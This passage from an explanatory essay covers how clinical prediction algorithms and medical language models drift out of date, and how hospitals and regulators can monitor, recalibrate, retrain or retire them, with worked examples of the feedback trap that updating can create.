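net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alerts, N the number of predictions, and p the risk at which the system raises an alert. The net benefit did not differ significantly between years either, and the researchers concluded that the models had lost no clinical utility.

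Staff at one of the hospitals might disagree, because the sepsis model there raised an alert for 11.9% of cases in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although the rate of sepsis was the same. That is 53 more alerts per 1,000 patients, and nearly all of them must have been false, since the model was not catching noticeably more sepsis. With the hospital's threshold of 2.67%, the formula counts about 36 false alarms as equal to one correct alert, so the extra alarms lower the model's score by the equivalent of only 1.5 cases per 1,000 patients. That weighting may be right, because sepsis kills, but the formula doesn't account for nurses who start to ignore alerts. The study used stored records, so no nurse was responding to the alerts. Most of its authors worked for the company that developed the models.

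### Language models and old advice

A language model can go out of date even when patients and their records don't change. It learns from a huge body of text, including old guidelines and years of articles that repeat them. When experts replace a guideline, the correct answer to the same question changes, but the old text is still there, and for a while there is more of it than of the new.

In *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes tested whether eight language models rely on outdated medical knowledge. They turned the conclusions of systematic reviews, which pool the research on a medical question, into questions for the models. The medical consensus had changed over time on 512 of these questions, and all eight models showed a reliance on outdated knowledge. The test does not show how often a doctor would get old advice today, because it used research reviews rather than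 the guidelines that doctors follow, and developers have since released much stronger models. A model trained on newer data would still miss changes made after its training, unless it also looked up current sources.

### How general is decay?

The evidence is too weak to support the claim in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) that most clinical AI models lose substantial effectiveness within years of deployment. One of the two studies the paper cites for this claim, Fernández-Narro's, covers only undeployed models at a single hospital. The German models kept their ranking ability for three or four years, and the veterans' models kept theirs for nine.

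It is much safer to claim only that predicted risks tend to drift away from actual rates, usually before the algorithm gets worse at ranking patients by risk. This happened with quite different types of algorithm in heart surgery, in veterans' hospitals and in all four of Kopanitsa's systems, but the German kidney injury models stayed well calibrated.

Where and when a model is used seems to matter at least as much as the disease it predicts. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that their kidney injury models were stable because laboratory values define the condition, whereas they identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, which depend on coding habits. But kidney injury models also drifted in the veterans' hospitals, in a study that ran for longer and during which the rate of kidney injury fell.

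An algorithm can also fail when its inputs change. Van Calster and colleagues describe one that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched on age, symptoms and other characteristics, as well as hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the request, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of what the algorithm had learned was how the hospital handled people with suspected fractures. Even a recently trained algorithm of this kind could fail as soon as the hospital buys a new scanner.

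## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing clinical algorithms

A test before purchase cannot show how an algorithm will perform with a scanner or coding system that the hospital adopts later. Coiera has come to put more weight on what happens after purchase. In *AI as an ecosystem* (*NEJM AI*, 2024), he wrote that traditional scientific methods may not be enough to evaluate generative AI, which is hard to inspect and can answer the same question differently each time. He argued that evaluators should rely less on assessment before sale and more on surveillance in real use.

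Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a case that supports Coiera. Researchers asked GPT-4, now an old model, the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of this variation may have been ordinary randomness rather than a change by the developer, but a hospital that had tested the model only once would have missed the variation either way.

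By 2026 Coiera wanted similar surveillance for all clinical AI. In *Don't Walk. Run*, a national policy roadmap for Australia, Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues (2026) write that current AI regulation is over 30 years old and was meant for technology that did one predictable thing. They want to replace this "certify once" model with ongoing checks that an algorithm is still fit for purpose. Governments would fund surveillance immediately, and hospitals would track clinical outcomes after installing a tool and calibrate it to their own patients and services. Each Australian state collects its own safety incident reports, and general practice has no formal way to report incidents.

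The roadmap opens with Coiera's old complaint about inertia, but he now proposes to fix it by adopting new things faster. None of the roadmap's 28 recommendations is about retiring a tool, which is surprising because he argued in 2017 that health systems have to retire things to learn.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Regulators built their systems around medicines, which stay in use in the UK for 37 years on average. The average medical device lasts 18 months, according to *Learning Health Systems provide a glide path to safe landing for AI*, published by Curcin, Delaney and colleagues in late 2025. If a manufacturer needs new approval for every adjustment to an algorithm, it may leave a deteriorating one unchanged.

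In his roadmap, Coiera suggests predetermined change control plans, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accepts. A manufacturer describes its planned changes when it first applies for approval. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, reported that under an earlier version of the guidance, a plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their impact. The FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer can make the changes listed in its plan without a new application for each one. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally binding.

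For example, a manufacturer might plan to adjust the algorithm's predicted risks each year, using the past twelve months of records, and to test the adjustment on patients whose records it had set aside. If it later wanted the algorithm to read X-rays as well, it would probably have to apply again.

In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device. Coiera and his co-authors say that assessment before sale will need to adapt, for instance by using change control plans, which suggests that such plans were not yet routine there in July 2026. They add that clinicians use general-purpose chatbots for clinical work, but that these escape scrutiny because their makers do not explicitly intend them for health care.

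Curcin and colleagues would have a learning health system do more of this work. Clinicians, data scientists, managers and patients would agree before launch on what counts as success. They would adopt an update only if it performed at least as well as the old version, and would retire an algorithm that could not meet its goals. They would also log each version and the data behind it, so that staff do not forget how the algorithm works and why.

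Unlike the roadmap, this plan covers retiring algorithms, but Curcin and colleagues admit that many institutions have only parts of such a system. The roadmap's proposal to have outside reviewers check each hospital's AI governance as part of existing accreditation seems easier to achieve.

### What monitoring can detect

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, divide monitoring into two statistical tests. One asks whether the data have changed since deployment. The other asks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount:

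M(before) − M(now) > τ

M is a measure such as the AUC, and τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. Few manufacturers seem prepared to run either test. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA.

The performance test matters more to patients, but it requires outcomes, which can arrive late. Suppose an algorithm predicts a 20% risk of an event within a year for 100 patients each month, and the true rate drops to 12%. The hospital has to wait a year for its first full count, which will be about 12 events instead of the expected 20. If the true rate were still 20%, a count that low would occur by chance about one month in 40, so a careful analyst would wait for more months of data before acting.

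Using an algorithm can leave some of the outcomes needed to check it unrecorded. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates an algorithm that advises doctors against ordering a laboratory test when it can predict the result with confidence. If doctors always follow the advice, nobody finds out whether those predictions were right. The paper proposes adding a random step, so that only chance and the algorithm's output determine which results are missing. For instance, a hospital could withhold the advice for a random tenth of these patients and count each of their results ten times when estimating the algorithm's accuracy.

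Hospitals can check inputs much sooner, but a change in inputs may be harmless. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested an unchanged algorithm that looks for tumours in microscope images. They compared images from three hospitals that used the same type of scanner with images from two new hospitals that used other types. By two standard measures, the images from both new hospitals had shifted by about 25 times the normal variation. The AUC fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the other, even though a third measure showed an even larger shift there.

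Guan and Zhou then measured the algorithm's confidence, defined as the average distance of its predictions from 50%. Confidence fell at the hospital where the algorithm did badly and rose at the other, so it distinguished the harmful change from the harmless one without outcome data. This is promising, but the result comes from two hospitals, and the measure would miss an algorithm that is wrong but has high confidence. For example, an algorithm that gives every patient a 20% risk has the same confidence whether the true rate is 20% or 12%.

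### Recalibrating and retraining

The cheapest repair is to leave the algorithm alone and adjust its outputs:

logit(p') = a + b logit(p)

Here p is the old prediction, p' is the new one, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The number a moves all the predictions up or down, and b changes how spread out they are. Among the 1,000 patients who each had a predicted risk of 20%, only 120 events occurred. Lowering their predictions from 20% to 12% requires a = −0.61 with b = 1. The same adjustment would lower another patient's predicted risk from 50% to 35%.

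If predictions are too extreme, b has to be below 1. Kopanitsa's sepsis system had a calibration slope of 0.69. With a at 0 and b at 0.69, a prediction of 90% becomes 82% and a prediction of 10% becomes 18%. Any positive b leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so if an algorithm has become worse at ranking patients, recalibration cannot fix the ranking.

Full retraining can also improve the ranking. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used records from an emergency department in Perth, Western Australia. Their algorithm used the first nursing assessment to predict whether a patient would be admitted, and they added up the predictions to forecast how many beds the hospital would need. They trained the algorithm on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from the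 next six years.

| Version | Mean AUC, 2018–2023 | Mean error in beds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.875 | 7.42 |
| Retrained every six months | 0.893 | 4.02 |
| Retrained every three months | 0.892 | 4.48 |

Retraining nearly halved the bed error, and retraining twice as often brought no further benefit. The unchanged version had an AUC of 0.860 and almost no bed error on the 2016–2017 data, so by AUC alone it seemed to improve over time. Bed errors also grew over time in the retrained versions. One likely reason is that each retraining used all the earlier data, so a recent change in patients carried little weight. Nobody acted on the predictions, which makes this a cleaner test of retraining than one in a working hospital would be.

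Some algorithms need less frequent attention. Scotland calculated a national score for the risk of emergency admission every month from 2013 to 2023 without updating the algorithm. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports that an unchanged version of the algorithm's successor showed no significant loss of performance over three years. Each patient's score still needed to be recalculated, because patients change over time.

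Another approach is to design an algorithm to last. Xiong and colleagues used past changes to derive a range of plausible future ones, and built a suicide risk model to withstand the worst of them. After eight years it had lost 7.65% of its ranking ability above chance, compared with more than 17% for a model trained on a single year. This approach would save some retraining, but they measured only ranking, and calibration usually worsens first.

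### When new training erases old ability

A developer can also keep training an existing algorithm on new patients, called continual learning. The risk is catastrophic forgetting, where new training erases old abilities. This can happen because a neural network uses the same internal numbers for many tasks, and training adjusts them only to reduce errors on the cases it is given. If a skin cancer algorithm trains for a year on images that include almost no cases of a rare cancer, it can lose its ability to recognise that cancer.

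Guan and colleagues list three protections: mixing old cases into the new training data, penalising large changes to the network, and freezing its most important parts. All three also make it harder for the algorithm to unlearn what is out of date, much as the old data in Perth may have slowed adjustment to new patients.

This resembles Coiera's problem of deciding which memories an organisation should keep, although the comparison is an inference. The developer wants the algorithm to forget old coding habits but retain what it learned about rare diseases. Both may simply have become uncommon in the new data, so someone with medical knowledge has to distinguish them and then test the updated algorithm separately on the rare cases.

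### The retraining trap

Updating can do harm even when every calculation is correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, suppose that staff treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%, and that treatment lowers the true risk from 20% to 12%. Each year the hospital recalibrates the algorithm to match the previous year's events.

| Year | Predicted risk | Do staff treat? | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
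| 1 | 20% | Yes | 120 |
| 2 | 12% | No | 200 |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 120 |
| 4 | 12% | No | 200 |

In year 2 the updated algorithm stops the treatment that had lowered the risk. Over four years the hospital has 640 events. It would have had 480 if it had kept the original algorithm, although an audit would have found that the original overestimated risk every year.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that repeated updating of this kind can leave predictions swinging permanently between two values. The predictions can also settle on one value if staff respond to them gradually. Suppose a prediction of 20% still leads to enough treatment to lower the event rate to 12%, but a prediction of 12% leads to less treatment and a rate of 15.2%. The predictions then settle at about 14.3%. The algorithm is now perfectly calibrated,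 but 143 patients a year have the event when 120 was possible.

In the intensive care simulation described by ACP Internist, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom a model correctly does not flag, so a loss means more false alarms. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when doctors had already been using a kidney injury model. These figures depend on how the researchers assumed doctors would respond, and results in real hospitals may differ. But the risk is greatest for hospitals that update most readily, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* warns learning health systems against indiscriminate updates.

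Liley and colleagues discuss several remedies. The simplest is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Their outcomes show what the risk would be without the score. If the hospital holds out 100 of the 1,000 patients, it should see about 20 events among them, eight more than if staff had used the score. Those eight extra events are a serious ethical problem, and even with 100 patients held out, chance could put the group's event rate anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

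Analysts could instead model the effect of treatment, so that the algorithm keeps predicting the risk without it. They would need to know who received treatment because of a prediction, so the researchers who ran the intensive care simulation want hospitals to track this. Even with such records, separating the effect of treatment from ordinary drift is difficult. A third option is to keep the score fixed and change the rule for acting on it. In the example, staff would keep treating patients at 20% because they know the figure is the risk without treatment.

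A change control plan does not prevent the trap. One that allowed yearly recalibration to the latest records would authorise the cycle in the table in advance. Liley and colleagues called an earlier FDA proposal for updating algorithms "potentially seriously flawed" for this reason. A manufacturer could address this in the plan's impact assessment by stating how it will distinguish the effects of successful treatment from drift.

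### Switching an algorithm off

Coiera's idea of active forgetting could apply to algorithms as well as services. This is an inference, but his 2017 design translates fairly directly into giving each algorithm an owner, an expiry test and a way to shut it down.

The owner would be a named person with the authority and budget to maintain the algorithm or stop it. Without an owner, maintenance is easy to neglect because it earns little credit. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article about eye care, calls on universities to treat retraining as scholarship and stop focusing on world firsts. Coiera had earlier made a similar argument about dismantling old processes.

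An expiry test is harder to write for an algorithm than for a ward checklist. A good test is whether patients do better when staff can see the score than when they cannot. This is better than retiring an algorithm when events fall well below its predictions, which would remove the most successful algorithms because staff who act on the predictions can prevent those events. The hold-out set provides the comparison, so a hospital willing to withhold the score for some patients gets evidence for both updating and withdrawal. Some problems, such as a sudden surge in alerts or a large share of missing inputs, call for suspension long before that evidence arrives.

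Hospitals can switch off an algorithm quickly when they have to. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts after the pattern of alerts changed, ACP Internist reports. But this emergency suspension offers little evidence of how a hospital would retire a tool that is slowly becoming useless.

A plan for shutting down an algorithm has to cover whatever depends on it, and for Scotland's admission score that includes its replacement. The new version predicts risk better. Among the 50,000 people it ranked as most at risk, about 4,000 more went on to have an emergency admission or die than among the 50,000 chosen by the old version. But the new version uses the old score as an input, so someone has to keep calculating the old score. General practitioners have also been acting on the old score for years, so the new version was trained on data from patients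 whose care the old one may have changed.

### Can staff work without it?

A hospital can safely withdraw an algorithm only if its staff can still do the work without it. Coiera (2026), in *Don't walk. Run. Australia urged to accelerate AI in healthcare*, warns that clinicians may come to agree with unsafe recommendations (automation bias) and lose essential skills in diagnosis and treatment. He thinks the danger may be greater for students and trainees, who are still developing those skills.

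Coiera gives no figures, and the size of the effect probably depends on the task. The Mississippi ambulance study offers some indirect support, since paramedics lost part of the benefit of their experience even while they stayed in the job. But getting a patient to hospital quickly is very different from reading a scan, and those paramedics had no algorithm to help them.

If Coiera is right, the two kinds of forgetting are connected, because a hospital that loses the skill an algorithm replaced can no longer retire the algorithm, even if its performance deteriorates badly. Regular shifts without the algorithm would keep the skill in use and show whether staff could manage if the algorithm failed. Experienced doctors would be practising something they already knew, but trainees who have always worked with the algorithm would have to learn the skill from scratch, so the hospital would need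 to start teaching them well before shutting the algorithm down.
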